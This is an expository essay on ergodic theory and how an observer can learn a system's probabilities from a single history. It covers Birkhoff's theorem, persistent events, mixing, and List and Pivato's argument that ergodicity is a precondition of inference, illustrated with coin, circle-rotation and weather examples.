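# Ergodicity and learning probabilities from a single history

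## The problem of learning from a single history

Ergodicity is a property of some systems that change over time. In an ergodic system, how often something happens in the long run matches its probability, so an observer could in principle work out the system's probabilities by counting. The idea comes from the nineteenth-century physics of gases and gave rise to a branch of mathematics called ergodic theory. It also bears on what scientists can learn from evidence, because they can observe only a single history of some of the systems they most want to understand.

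A chemist who wants to know how often a reaction fails can run it two hundred times and count the failures. Nobody can do this with the universe, the climate or the world economy, yet people attach probabilities to what these systems do. Suppose an economist puts the chance of a recession next year at 30 per cent. There will either be a recession or not, and neither outcome would show that the chance was 30 per cent. The number seems to concern a range of ways the year might go, most of which will never happen or provide any data. List and Pivato (2019), in *Dynamic and stochastic systems as a framework for metaphysics and the philosophy of science*, describe investigators in this position as "stuck in a single history", since they cannot observe the alternatives and have only that history as evidence.

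### Histories, events and time shifts

Suppose time comes in steps, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the system is in some state at each step. A *history* is the complete sequence of states the system passes through. If someone tosses a coin once a day forever, the states are heads and tails, and a history is an endless sequence such as H, T, T, H, H, T, … For the climate, a state would be a full description of the atmosphere and oceans on one day, and a history would be the sequence of these descriptions over all days. The laws of the system usually permit a great many histories, but only one of them happens.

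An *event* is a set of possible histories. "Heads on the third toss" is the set of all sequences with H in third place, and the event occurs if the actual history belongs to that set. "Never two tails in a row" is also an event, although no finite number of tosses can confirm that it has occurred. A probability over histories assigns each event a number between 0 and 1, excluding certain badly behaved sets that make no difference here. For independent tosses of a fair coin, "heads on the third toss" has probability 1/2 and "heads on the first toss, tails on the second" has probability 1/4. These probabilities are defined over all possible histories, but an observer sees only the early part of one.

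List and Pivato mostly take these probabilities to be objective chances, which are features of the system itself, but their mathematics works equally well if the probabilities are an observer's degrees of belief.

A *time shift* describes the same history from a later moment. Shifting H, T, T, H, H, … by one step drops the first toss and leaves T, T, H, H, … (In a system whose past has no beginning, the shift moves earlier states further into the past instead of dropping them.) If the first sequence describes the world as seen on Monday, the second describes the same world as seen on Tuesday.

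A system is *stationary* if time shifts leave its probabilities unchanged. Write T for the one-step shift and T⁻¹E for the set of histories that belong to E once shifted. Stationarity is then the condition that

Pr(T⁻¹E) = Pr(E) for every event E.

If E is "heads on the third toss", T⁻¹E is "heads on the fourth toss", so these must be equally probable. Patterns must also keep the same probability, so heads followed by tails must be as probable on tosses 100 and 101 as on tosses 1 and 2. A coin with a fixed bias and independent tosses meets the condition, but a coin that wears down with use, so that its chance of heads gradually rises from 0.5 to 0.6, does not. The states of a stationary system can vary widely from one time to the next, as long as the probabilities stay the same.

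### What an observer can test from inside

Some general claims are easy enough to test within one history. Suppose that state x always leads to state y at the next step. One could state this with a date, as the claim that a system in x at time 5 will be in y at time 6. The observer sees times 5 and 6 only once, so she can test this claim only once. If the claim is instead that the next state is y whenever the current state is x, she can test it every time x appears. List and Pivato reserve the word "law" for undated regularities like this, which still hold when the temporal standpoint changes, and they argue that this is why someone who observes only one history can test laws.

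They illustrate this with Coulomb's torsion balance, which measures the force between electrically charged objects. Physicists have repeated the experiment many thousands of times. If electrostatic forces work the same way at all times, every repetition is evidence about the same law, even though all of them took place in the single history of the universe. The laboratory is therefore less special than it first seemed, because the chemist's two hundred runs are also stretches of a single history. She pools them because she assumes that the date makes no difference.

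That assumption could be false, and the ordinary problem of induction remains, because a thousand cases of x followed by y do not guarantee that y will follow the next x. Still, a single history can refute the claim that y always follows x if it contains one case of x followed by something else.

Probabilities are harder to learn than exceptionless laws. Suppose the claim is that whenever the state is in some set Y, there is a 50 per cent chance that it will be in another set Z at the next step. Let Y be the days of low pressure and Z the days of rain, ignoring the seasons. If the pressure is low today, rain tomorrow is compatible with every probability of rain above 0, and a dry day with every probability below 1. No finite run of wet and dry days can strictly contradict the 50 per cent figure, whereas one counterexample contradicts an exceptionless law. As List and Pivato point out, to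 observe the probability itself, one would apparently have to go through the same two days many times. Stationarity allows someone who already knows the probability for one date to apply it to every other date, but it doesn't tell her how to learn that probability.

The natural way to estimate the probability of rain the day after low pressure is to go through fifty years of records, pick out the days of low pressure, and calculate what fraction were followed by a day with rain. Forecasters often do this, and it is reasonable. But inferring a probability over all possible histories from a fraction observed in one of them requires an argument.

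### The law of large numbers

For coin tosses, the law of large numbers shows how an observer can learn a probability from a single history. Suppose the tosses are independent, each with the same probability p of heads. Then, with probability 1, the frequency of heads converges to p as the number of tosses grows without limit. List and Pivato call a history "well-behaved" if its frequency of heads converges to p, so the well-behaved histories together have probability 1. An observer in any one of them who keeps counting will get as close to p as she likes, without needing to see any other history.

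"With probability 1" is weaker than "always". An endless run of heads is a possible history of a fair coin. Its probability is at most (1/2)ⁿ for every n, because the first n tosses must all be heads, so its probability is 0. The same reasoning gives probability 0 to every other individual sequence, including the one that actually occurs, so an event with probability 0 is not necessarily impossible.

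In many possible histories of a fair coin, the frequency of heads does not tend to 1/2. If H, T, T repeats forever, the frequency tends to 1/3. If one head is followed by two tails, then four heads, then eight tails, with each run twice as long as the last, the frequency swings between roughly 1/3 and 2/3 and never settles. There are infinitely many such histories, but together they have probability 0. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ergodic Hierarchy* (2011) compares them to a line on a sheet of paper, which has infinitely many points but no area.

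Learning probabilities by counting may seem circular, because the observer's assurance that counting works is itself a statement about probability. Histories in which heads come up a third of the time are negligible if the coin is fair, but have probability 1 if p is 1/3. For the coin, this circularity is fairly harmless. The law of large numbers holds whatever p is, so she can know that the frequency will almost certainly converge to p without knowing p in advance. But she must assume that the tosses are independent and the bias constant. She must also set aside the exceptional histories, and that step is open to dispute. Badino (2005), in *The Foundational Role of Ergodic Theory*, reviews the attempts to justify it in physics and concludes that it remains an assumption, one that depends on how the physicist has chosen to measure the size of sets of states.

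The assumption of independence is the more pressing worry for one-off systems, because today's weather affects tomorrow's, and this year's debts affect next year's output. Estimating probabilities by counting in these systems therefore needs a more general justification than the law of large numbers for coin tosses.

### Time averages and ensemble averages

The general question is about two ways of taking an average. A *time average* is the average of a quantity along one history. If someone plays the lottery on three Saturdays and wins $10, nothing and $50, the time average of her winnings is $20. An *ensemble average* is the average of a quantity over all possible histories, weighted by their probabilities. Its everyday counterpart is the average height of the pupils in a school, which one finds by measuring every pupil once, without following anyone as they grow. (Both examples come from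 the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy; physicists often write "phase average" or "space average" for the second kind.)

In symbols, let f assign a number to each history h, such as today's temperature. The time average of f along h is the limit, as n goes to infinity, of

[ f(h) + f(Th) + f(T²h) + … + f(Tⁿ⁻¹h) ] / n,

where T²h is the history after two shifts, and so on. The ensemble average is the integral ∫ f dPr, which for a system with only a few possible histories is just a weighted sum. To deal with an event, let f be 1 for histories in which the event occurs and 0 for the rest. The time average is then the event's frequency and the ensemble average is its probability. The time average may differ from one history to another, whereas the ensemble average is a single number for the whole system.

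The time average and the probability can differ even when the system is stationary. Suppose someone picks at random between a two-headed coin and a two-tailed coin, then tosses the chosen coin forever. The probability of heads is 1/2 on every toss, and shifting the sequence in time doesn't change that. But there are only two possible histories: all heads, where the time average of heads is 1, and all tails, where it is 0. An observer in either history will never see a frequency of 1/2. After a million heads she would conclude that heads is certain, and it isn't obvious that she would be wrong.

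### Where the word comes from

Physicists met the same question in the theory of gases. The state of a gas of N molecules consists of all their positions and momenta, 6N numbers in all, and in classical mechanics the state at one moment determines the entire history, or trajectory. In 1868 Ludwig Boltzmann treated the probability of a state as the fraction of time the gas spends in it, and in 1871 he put forward the hypothesis that the atoms of a warm body pass through all the positions and velocities its energy allows. He had doubts about it, and Jos Uffink, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Boltzmann's Work in Statistical Physics* (2004), quotes his admission that the proof "has not been provided". Paul and Tatiana Ehrenfest later named it the ergodic hypothesis, after *Ergode*, a term that Gallavotti (1994), in *Ergodicity, ensembles, irreversibility in Boltzmann and beyond*,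 traces to a paper Boltzmann published in 1884. If the hypothesis were true, time averages and ensemble averages would agree, but every state of a given energy would also have to lie on a single trajectory, as Reichert (2023) explains in *The ergodic hypothesis*. A trajectory is one-dimensional, while the states of a given energy form a space of vastly more dimensions, and in 1913 Artur Rosenthal and Michel Plancherel separately proved that a trajectory cannot pass through every point of that space. A weaker hypothesis, that the trajectory comes as close as one likes to every state, was very hard to prove for any given system, and Badino notes that in some systems it holds while the two averages still disagree. In 1931 and 1932, George Birkhoff and John von Neumann published nearly simultaneous papers that Moore (2015), in *Ergodic theorem, ergodic theory, and statistical mechanics*, presents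 as the key to a sixty-year-old problem. Von Neumann's theorem concerns convergence on average over all starting states. Birkhoff's matters more to an observer with one history, because it concerns individual trajectories. It shows that in a stationary system the time average exists for all starting states outside a set of probability 0, and that it equals the ensemble average if the system is ergodic in the modern sense, meaning that its states do not split into two groups, each of positive probability, that no trajectory crosses between.

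Physicists can repeat an experiment on a new sample of gas, but someone studying the universe or an economy has only one history to observe. How much the theorem helps in that case is much more contentious, and there are five broad views. List and Pivato hold that ergodicity is a precondition of learning a system's probabilities from its history, and perhaps of scientific inference in general. A second view, with roots in Boltzmann's own practice, is that the probability of a state is the share of time the system spends in it, so long-run frequency and probability are the same thing. Those who take probability to be degree of belief start from an observer's opinions and ask how she should revise them as the history unfolds, whether or not the world is ergodic. Others mainly want to forecast the rest of the history they are in, and argue that this requires less than ergodicity. Some economists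 maintain that economies are not ergodic and that past frequencies are therefore no guide to the probabilities of what comes next.

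## What ergodicity is and why persistent events have probability 0 or 1

Counting fails with the two-headed and two-tailed coins because the coin is chosen once and that choice determines every later toss. The observer still has the same coin on day 1,000, so she sees the result of only one choice, however many tosses she records. Ergodicity is a condition on persistent events, such as her having the two-headed coin.

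### Persistent events

A *persistent event* holds of a history exactly when it holds of every time-shifted version of that history. In symbols, E is persistent if

T⁻¹E = E,

so that a history h belongs to E if and only if Th does. Mathematicians say "invariant event". List and Pivato gloss it as "an event one cannot escape from by moving forward in time". The equation also rules out entering: a history outside E stays outside, however far one shifts it.

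Most ordinary events are not persistent. For example, "heads on the third toss" is true of H, T, H, T, T, … but false after one shift. "Heads comes up infinitely often" is persistent, because dropping one toss from an infinite sequence cannot change whether infinitely many heads remain. "The frequency of heads tends to 1/3" is also persistent, because dropping one toss does not change the limit. In a perfectly isolated gas, "the total energy is 5 joules" is persistent because the energy never changes. The set of all possible histories and the empty set also trivially satisfy the equation.

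A system is *ergodic* if it is stationary and

Pr(E) = 0 or Pr(E) = 1 for every persistent event E.

Suppose a persistent event E has probability 0.4, and an observer tries to learn this probability by counting the days on which E holds. Because E is persistent, it either holds every day or never holds. In every possible history, then, the frequency she records is 1 or 0, however long she watches. The frequency of a persistent event can match its probability only if the probability is also 1 or 0.

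So the condition is clearly necessary if counting is to work for every event. It is much less obvious that the condition is sufficient, because it applies only to persistent events, which are mostly about the infinitely long run, and not to ordinary events like heads, rain or recessions. Birkhoff's theorem shows that it is sufficient by connecting persistent events to the long-run frequencies of ordinary ones.

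### Birkhoff's theorem

Take any stationary system, ergodic or not, and any quantity f for which the ensemble average of |f| is finite. Birkhoff proved that, with probability 1, the time average of f exists. He also identified its value, which is the average of f over those histories that agree with the actual one about every persistent event. (The formal expression is E(f | I), the conditional expectation of f given the collection I of persistent events.)

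This is easiest to see when the persistent events sort the histories into separate groups G₁, G₂, … of positive probability, and no persistent event divides a group any further. The economists Hansen and Sargent, in *Stochastic Processes and Laws of Large Numbers*, write out this case. In almost every history in group Gⱼ, the time average of f is

∫ f dPr taken over Gⱼ, divided by Pr(Gⱼ),

which is the ensemble average within that group alone. With the two-headed and two-tailed coins, the groups are "all heads" and "all tails".

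In an ergodic system a single group has probability 1, so the average within the group is the ensemble average for the whole system. The ergodic case of the theorem is therefore that, with probability 1,

[ f(h) + f(Th) + … + f(Tⁿ⁻¹h) ] / n → ∫ f dPr as n grows.

In particular, the frequency of an event converges to its probability.

Birkhoff's own proof was long. Dębowski (2019), in *Ergodic Properties for Stationary Measures*, reproduces a much shorter one that Adriano Garsia published in 1965. We first subtract from f its average within the group, so that the new f averages 0 over every persistent event. We then need to show that the running averages of f tend to 0. For a small positive number ε, let G be the event that the upper limit of the running averages exceeds ε. G is persistent, because dropping one step cannot change an upper limit. In every history in G, the running total of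 f − ε becomes positive at some point. By Garsia's inequality for stationary systems, the integral of a quantity over the set of histories in which its running total ever becomes positive is at least 0. Applied to f − ε on G, this makes the integral over G at least 0. But f contributes nothing to that integral, since it averages 0 over persistent events, so the integral equals −ε·Pr(G). This is at least 0 only if Pr(G) = 0. The same argument with −f in place of f shows that the averages do not keep falling below −ε either.

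The proof requires stationarity. Garsia's inequality comes from comparing the largest running total starting today with the largest starting tomorrow, and these have the same ensemble average only if a time shift leaves the probabilities unchanged. The proof does not use independence, so the theorem also applies to systems in which today affects tomorrow.

If the weather is stationary and ergodic, the theorem also justifies the forecaster in estimating the probability of rain on the day after low pressure from her records. Let E be "low pressure today" and D "rain tomorrow". List and Pivato point out that she can estimate Pr(E) and Pr(E and D) by counting, then divide the second by the first. If 10,000 days of records contain 3,000 days of low pressure, and rain followed 1,500 of these, the estimates are 0.3 and 0.15, and the estimated conditional probability is 0.5. However, the theorem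 concerns the limit, so it can't be used to determine whether 10,000 days are enough.

### The converse

Even when a system is not ergodic, the frequency of a single event can match its probability. Suppose someone chooses with equal probability between a fair coin and a device that strictly alternates heads and tails, starting at random. The event "the sequence alternates from some point on" is persistent. It has probability 1 with the device and 0 with the fair coin, so its overall probability is 1/2 and the system is not ergodic. Yet in almost every history the frequency of heads is 1/2, which matches the probability of heads.

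The mismatch appears in pairs of tosses. Two heads in a row have frequency 1/4 with the fair coin and 0 with the alternating device, but their overall probability is 1/8. Dębowski notes that, in general, a stationary system is ergodic if and only if, with probability 1, the frequency of every finite string of states equals its probability. So a stationary system that is not ergodic must have some finite string, which an observer can count, whose frequency differs from its probability in a set of histories with positive probability.

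The converse of the ergodic theorem has a very short proof if one allows all events, persistent ones included. Assume that for every event the frequency equals the probability, with probability 1. Let G be any persistent event, and let g be 1 for histories in G and 0 for the rest. In a history that belongs to G, the frequency of G is 1, so

g × (frequency of G) = g.

In a history outside G both sides are 0, and the equation still holds. By assumption the frequency of G is Pr(G), so with probability 1

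g × Pr(G) = g.

The ensemble average of g is Pr(G). Averaging both sides over all histories therefore gives

Pr(G)² = Pr(G),

and 0 and 1 are the only numbers equal to their own squares.

Each condition implies the other, so authors differ over which to use as the definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines ergodicity as the agreement of the two averages and derives the condition on persistent events. List and Pivato define it by the condition on persistent events. Crutchfield and Jurgens (2025) state both conditions in *Agentic Information Theory*, a paper about agents that track a changing environment.

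Crutchfield and Jurgens also prove that if a system is stationary and ergodic, so is any series of readings computed in a fixed way from a finite window of its states, such as a three-day average temperature at one weather station. This is useful because nearly every observer sees only part of a system. The result holds because a persistent event about the readings is also a persistent event about the underlying states, so its probability is 0 or 1. The readings can also be ergodic when the system is not. If someone chooses at random between a red fair coin and a blue fair coin and tosses it repeatedly, the event that the coin is red is persistent and has probability 1/2, but a person who hears only the results of the tosses observes an ergodic sequence.

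### Events that one can enter but not leave

To illustrate persistent events, List and Pivato give "all heads", the event that contains only the history H, H, H, … With time running 1, 2, 3, …, this is not quite right. The history T, H, H, H, … is not all heads, but shifting it by one step drops the tails and leaves a history that is. So T⁻¹E contains two histories where E contains one, and the two sets are not equal. One cannot leave "all heads" by moving forward, but one can enter it. (The example is correct if time has no beginning, since the tails would then remain in the past. It is also correct for the two-headed and two-tailed coins, because T, H, H, H, … is not a possible history of that system.)

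The slip does no harm, because in a stationary system an event that one cannot leave differs from a persistent event only by a set of probability 0. Suppose that E is such an event, so that every history in E is still in E after a shift. Then T⁻¹E contains E and perhaps some additional histories that enter E at the next step. Stationarity requires Pr(T⁻¹E) = Pr(E), so those additional histories have total probability 0. The same holds for histories that enter E after any other number of steps. Let E* be the event that the history is in E sooner or later. E* is persistent, since a history reaches E eventually if and only if its shifted version does. E* consists of E and a sequence of sets that each have probability 0, so Pr(E*) = Pr(E). If the system is ergodic, Pr(E*) is 0 or 1, and therefore Pr(E) is too.

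Informally, if histories had a positive probability of entering E and could never leave, E would become more probable over time, and the system would not be stationary. A later version of Hansen and Sargent's chapter, *Laws of Large Numbers and Stochastic Processes*, has an example with four states. State 1 leads to state 2, state 2 leads back to state 1, state 3 leads to state 1, and state 4 leads to state 2. The system can enter the pair {1, 2} but never leave it. Nothing leads to states 3 and 4, so the only stationary probabilities are 0 for each of them and 1/2 for each of states 1 and 2.

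For "all heads", E* is the event "only finitely many tails". E* is strictly persistent, and for a fair coin it has probability 0, as does "all heads".

The extended condition sometimes determines a probability with little calculation. "Never two tails in a row" is another event that a sequence can enter but not leave by shifting. For example, T, T, H, H, H, … enters it after one shift. In an ergodic system, the event must have probability 0 or 1. A fair coin lands tails on both of the first two tosses a quarter of the time, so the probability cannot be 1 and must be 0.

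One can relax the definition further to include every event E that differs from T⁻¹E only on a set of probability 0. Marek Biskup's *MATH 275B notes* (2025) prove that each such event differs from a strictly persistent one only on a set of probability 0, so ergodicity is the same whichever class of events one uses.

### Independent tosses

Take a coin with any fixed bias p and independent tosses. To show that the process is ergodic, we have to show that every persistent event has probability 0 or 1. We can do this indirectly, without the hopeless task of checking each event, by showing that every persistent event is independent of itself.

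Let E be a persistent event. A history belongs to E exactly when it still belongs to E after n shifts, which delete its first n tosses. So whether a history belongs to E depends only on the tosses after the nth. Since this holds for every n, E is independent of every event that concerns only finitely many tosses.

But E is itself an event about tosses, and events about finitely many tosses can approximate any event as closely as one likes. For each small δ there is some number n, and some event F about the first n tosses, such that E and F disagree only in a set of histories of probability less than δ. Because E and F are independent,

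Pr(E and F) = Pr(E) × Pr(F).

As δ shrinks, F approaches E, so the left side tends to Pr(E) and the right side to Pr(E)². Again Pr(E) = Pr(E)², so Pr(E) is 0 or 1. Biskup gets this result by citing Kolmogorov's zero-one law, under which any event that no finite number of tosses can affect has probability 0 or 1.

The law of large numbers for a coin is then a special case of Birkhoff's theorem, which also applies to patterns of tosses. If heads has probability 0.3, the pattern heads-tails-heads has probability 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.063, and in almost every history 6.3 per cent of tosses begin this pattern in the long run.

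### A bag with two coins

A bag holds two coins. One lands heads with probability 0.3 and the other with probability 0.7. Someone draws a coin at random and tosses it forever. The probability of heads on any toss is ½ × 0.3 + ½ × 0.7 = 0.5. The system is stationary because a time shift doesn't change the probabilities for either coin, so it doesn't change their average.

The process of drawing one of the two coins at random and tossing it forever is not ergodic, because "the frequency of heads tends to 0.7" is a persistent event with probability 1/2, the chance of drawing the second coin. By Birkhoff's general theorem, the frequency of heads converges to 0.3 or to 0.7 with probability 1. An observer who counts heads will settle on 0.3 or 0.7 and will never have reason to say 0.5, which is the average of the two coins' probabilities.

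Her answer of 0.7 is right if she wants to know how the coin in her hand behaves. If she wants the probability of heads before the draw, it is off by 0.2, and tossing the coin more won't correct it. Much of the disagreement over ergodicity is about which of these probabilities she should have been trying to learn.

The missing information is the composition of the draw. Suppose the 0.7 coin had a 90 per cent chance of coming out of the bag. The overall probability of heads would then be 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.66, yet every history produced by the 0.7 coin would look just as it did before. Hansen and Sargent state the general point: long runs of data can disclose probabilities within a group of histories that share their persistent events, but they are silent about the probabilities of the groups. One may change those at will, and the data will fit equally well. (Every stationary system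 is a mixture of ergodic ones in this way, although the mixture may involve infinitely many.)

The tosses from the bag are also not independent, even though the tosses of each coin are. Two heads in a row have probability ½ × 0.09 + ½ × 0.49 = 0.29, which is more than 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. After one head, the probability of another is 0.29/0.5 = 0.58, because the first head is evidence that the coin is the 0.7 one. In the later version of their chapter, Hansen and Sargent make the same contrast between a coin known to be fair and a brass tack with an unknown chance of landing on its head. A statistician can learn nothing about the next toss from past tosses of the coin, but she can learn something from past tosses of the tack, so the tack's tosses are not independent under her own probabilities.

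Biskup proves that when the order of the tosses does not affect their probability, as in these sequences, a sequence is ergodic if and only if its tosses are independent with a single fixed bias. This equivalence need not hold when order matters, and neither of the next two examples has independent steps.

### Rotation of a circle

A point moves clockwise around a circle of circumference 1. Each step covers the same irrational distance α, such as √2 − 1, or about 0.414. The starting position is random, and each arc is as likely to contain it as any other arc of the same length. The starting position determines the whole history. The system is stationary because rotating the circle does not change the length of an arc.

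It is also ergodic. Since the start fixes the history, an event is just a set of starting positions, and its probability is the set's total length. Suppose some persistent set G had a length strictly between 0 and 1. A set of positive length is very dense somewhere, so G fills 99 per cent of some short arc. The complement of G also has positive length, so G fills at most 1 per cent of some other arc of the same length. Because α is irrational, the point never returns exactly to where it started, and repeated rotation eventually carries the first arc as close as one likes to the second. Rotation leaves G unchanged because G is persistent, so G also fills 99 per cent of the rotated arc. G would then fill almost all of the second arc as well as almost none of it, which is impossible.

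By Birkhoff's theorem, the point therefore spends 30 per cent of its time in an arc of length 0.3, for almost every starting position. An observer who knew nothing about the mechanism could learn that probability by counting how often the point is in the arc. The only randomness is in the choice of starting position, so a system can be ergodic even if its motion is completely deterministic.

If α is rational, ergodicity fails. With α = 1/4, the point cycles through four equally spaced positions. Either one or two of them lie in the arc from 0 to 0.3, depending on the start, so the point spends either 1/4 or 1/2 of its time there. These fractions have probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, respectively. They average to 0.3, the length of the arc, but no single history has a frequency of 0.3.

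The failure depends on the distribution over starting states as well as on the rule of motion, so it makes little sense to ask whether a rule is ergodic without specifying that distribution. If the starting position instead has probability 1/4 of being at each of four points spaced a quarter of the circle apart, every history visits all four and the system is ergodic again.

### Strict alternation

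If we shorten that cycle to two opposite points, labelled heads and tails, and make each step half a turn, the system strictly alternates. It has two possible histories, H, T, H, T, … and T, H, T, H, …, each with probability 1/2. Stationarity requires this random start, because if the sequence always began with heads, heads would be certain on the first toss and impossible on the second.

A shift turns each history into the other, so neither alone is a persistent event. The only persistent events are the set containing both histories, with probability 1, and the empty set, with probability 0. The system is therefore ergodic, and in both histories the frequency of heads is 1/2, equal to its probability. The frequencies of pairs also match their probabilities, with "heads then tails" beginning at half of the steps and "heads then heads" at none. Someone who counted only single outcomes might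 mistake this for a fair coin, but counting pairs would reveal the difference.

What the alternating sequence lacks is *mixing*. A system is mixing if, for all events A and B,

Pr(A and T⁻ⁿB) → Pr(A) × Pr(B) as n grows,

so that events far apart in time become nearly independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a shot of scotch in a glass of water. After enough stirring, every part of the glass contains the same proportion of scotch, wherever the scotch went in. Let A and B both be "heads now" in the alternating system. The probability of heads at both times is 1/2 if n is even and 0 if n is odd, so it never approaches 1/4. Someone who knows today's outcome can name the outcome a million steps from now.

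However, the running average of the values 1/2, 0, 1/2, 0, … does tend to 1/4. Dębowski proves that, for stationary systems, this averaged version of the mixing condition is equivalent to ergodicity. Mixing implies ergodicity, because if A and B are the same persistent event G, the condition reduces to Pr(G) = Pr(G)². Ergodicity does not imply mixing, since the alternating sequence is ergodic but not mixing.

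Proving that a system is mixing is often a convenient way to prove that it is ergodic. Dębowski considers stationary systems in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the present state. Such a system is mixing if the probability of moving from any state to any state, including itself, is at least some fixed positive number. In a crude model of the weather that meets this condition, a wet day follows a wet day with probability 0.7 and a dry day with probability 0.2. The long-run probability of a wet day is then 0.4. If today is wet, the probability of a wet day is 0.7 tomorrow, 0.475 three days from now and about 0.405 in a week. The dependence on today's weather dies away, and the fraction of wet days in almost any single history converges to 0.4.

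## The view that ergodicity is a precondition of scientific inference

List and Pivato use the ergodic theorem to answer the philosophical question of what a system must be like for an observer inside it to find out how it works. They argue that the system needs enough symmetry for observations made at one time to bear on other times. If the observer also wants to learn the system's probabilities, the system must be ergodic. They require symmetry because of their account of what a law is.

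### Laws and brute necessities

A *symmetry*, in their sense, is a transformation of histories that leaves the system as a whole unchanged. It maps the set of possible histories onto itself and preserves every conditional probability. In a stationary system, time shifts are symmetries. In classical mechanics, moving everything three metres to the left and exchanging two particles of equal mass are also symmetries. Exchanging heads and tails is a symmetry for a fair coin but not for a biased one.

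List and Pivato call a statement nomologically necessary if it is true in every history that the system permits. Wilfrid Sellars held in 1948 that any such statement is a law of nature. List and Pivato also require that every symmetry of the system leave the statement unchanged, as is the case for "whenever the state is x, the next state is y" and the conservation of energy. Suppose instead that in every possible history, if the state at time 5 is x, then the state at time 6 is y. They call this a "brute necessity" because it is necessary, but a shift of two time steps turns it into a different statement, about times 7 and 8.

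The definition needs both invariance and necessity. Bas van Fraassen considered defining laws by invariance alone but rejected the idea, because the number of planets in the solar system stays the same however one shifts or rotates the whole system, yet it is not a law. List and Pivato reply that the number is not necessary, since the laws permit solar systems with more or fewer planets.

They argue that an observer of one history can test laws repeatedly but can test a brute necessity only once. In a footnote they raise a difficulty. If a statement about times 5 and 6 holds in every possible history, and shifting a possible history in time always gives a possible history, then the matching statements about times 7 and 8, 9 and 10, and so on must hold too. So the observer can apparently test a brute necessity as often as she likes. They answer that she would really be testing the conjunction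 of all these dated statements, which is a law.

That answer seems right, but it makes the distinction shallower than it first appears. In a system with time symmetry, every dated necessity follows from some undated law, so the distinction concerns which statement the evidence supports. In a system whose only symmetry is the trivial one that changes nothing, the distinction disappears, because no transformation could alter a necessity and every necessity would therefore count as a law. List and Pivato accept this as a degenerate case and add that science in such a system would be seriously limited anyway.

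### From laws to probabilities

A probabilistic law is a feature of the system's probabilities that every symmetry preserves, for example that rain follows low pressure with probability 0.5 on any date. If we already know this probability for one date, we can use symmetry to infer it for the others, but we cannot use symmetry alone to learn it for the date we start with.

List and Pivato fill this gap with ergodicity, which lets the observer estimate the conditional probability of rain as a ratio of two frequencies.

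Even this doesn't recover everything in their definition of a system, which includes probabilities conditional on events that have probability 0. If pressure varies continuously, the event that it is exactly 1,000 hectopascals usually has probability 0. Almost no history contains such a day, so the ratio of frequencies is 0/0. An observer can use narrower and narrower bands of pressure instead, so the loss is small in practice.

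### Shifts in space as well as time

The argument also works for systems spread out in space. A history then assigns a state to each place at each time, and a shift re-describes it from another place and time. An event is persistent if an observer cannot change whether it holds by waiting or travelling. List and Pivato call the system spatiotemporally ergodic if every persistent event has probability 0 or 1.

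To estimate the probability of an event E, take all shifts by a whole number of units, from 1 to r, in each of the three directions of space and in time. There are r⁴ of them. Let N be the number of these shifts after which E occurs. The spatiotemporal ergodic theorem states that, with probability 1,

N / r⁴ → Pr(E) as r grows.

With r = 10, an observer who can survey the whole block has 10,000 cases to count, whereas one who stays in a single place has 10. (The 10,000 cases may depend heavily on one another, so they need not be worth a thousand times as much.)

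Whether a person can learn a probability can depend on whether they travel. In an endless row of fair coins, each tossed once long ago and left lying, a person who stays beside one coin sees the same face forever. "The coin here shows heads" is persistent under time shifts and has probability 1/2, so the system is not ergodic with time shifts alone. A person who walks along the row finds that half the coins show heads. If shifts along the row are also included, this statement is no longer persistent, and the system is ergodic.

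List and Pivato conclude that ergodicity is generally easier to satisfy in a system with more symmetries. An event must survive every symmetry to count as persistent, so such a system has fewer persistent events. If the only symmetry is the trivial one, every event is persistent. Ergodicity would then require every event to have probability 0 or 1, so no system with any chance in it could be ergodic.

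The bag with a 0.3 coin and a 0.7 coin raises a difficulty for this lesson. If each coin is equally likely to be drawn, exchanging heads and tails is a symmetry, because it turns one coin into the other. List and Pivato's definition allows any set of symmetries, so we can add this exchange to the time shifts, and the bag then becomes ergodic. "The frequency of heads tends to 0.7" is no longer persistent, because the exchange turns it into "the frequency of heads tends to 0.3".

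Under the theorem, the observer now averages over her record and its mirror image. If she holds the 0.7 coin, two heads in a row have frequency 0.49 in her record and 0.09 in the mirror image. The average, 0.29, is the probability before the draw. But she has never seen the other coin, so she had to assume the symmetry to supply the half of the data she never collected. If the 0.7 coin had a 90 per cent chance of being drawn, her tosses would look the same, but the exchange would not be a symmetry and the right answer would be 0.45. Extra symmetries therefore make ergodicity easier to satisfy, but the observer needs grounds for believing in them. For shifts along a row of coins, she can look for those grounds by examining other coins in the row.

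### What ergodicity is needed for

List and Pivato present ergodicity as a prerequisite for learning probabilities from a single history, and add that it "may be considered a prerequisite for scientific inference more generally". These are separate claims, and the evidence for them is very uneven.

The claim about probabilities is a theorem if it means *all* of a system's probabilities. A stationary system in which every event's frequency matches its probability, with probability 1, must be ergodic. *A Field Guide to Recent Work on the Foundations of Statistical Mechanics* (2008) defines ergodicity by this agreement. It calls a system ergodic if and only if, for *every* integrable function, the time average equals the average over all states, except perhaps on a set of states of measure zero.

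Without the word "every", the claim is false. The probability that two successive tosses differ is 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42 for both the 0.3 coin and the 0.7 coin. It is therefore also 0.42 before the draw, and in almost every history successive tosses differ with that frequency. An observer can learn this probability by counting, even though the bag is not ergodic under time shifts. She can also learn that three tosses in a row are not all alike with probability 0.63. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, call a process non-ergodic *with respect to* a particular quantity when that quantity's time average fails to exist or to match its ensemble average. On this definition the bag is non-ergodic with respect to heads but not with respect to changes from one toss to the next.

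But the observer can't learn from her tosses which of her frequencies match the probabilities for the whole system. If the other coin in the bag had a bias of 0.6, the probability that two tosses differ would be 0.45 before the draw, but she would still record 0.42 with the 0.7 coin she drew. To know that 0.42 is correct for the whole system, she needs to know something about the coin she didn't draw.

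Physicists often don't need all the probabilities. *Logical Structure of Physical Probability Assertions* allows for a "large-number condition" that gives the theorem's result even without ergodicity. For example, the pressure of a gas sums the effects of so many molecules that it is nearly the same in almost every state of a given energy, so almost any history will give nearly the right average.

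The claim that scientific inference in general requires ergodicity is much weaker. In their 2015 preprint, List and Pivato wrote that ergodicity is "what allows us to generalize from local observations to global laws". The published version gives that role to symmetries, which is an improvement. If someone picks either a two-headed or a two-tailed coin and tosses it forever, the system isn't ergodic, but "every toss lands the same way as the last" is still a law of the system, and an observer can keep testing it.

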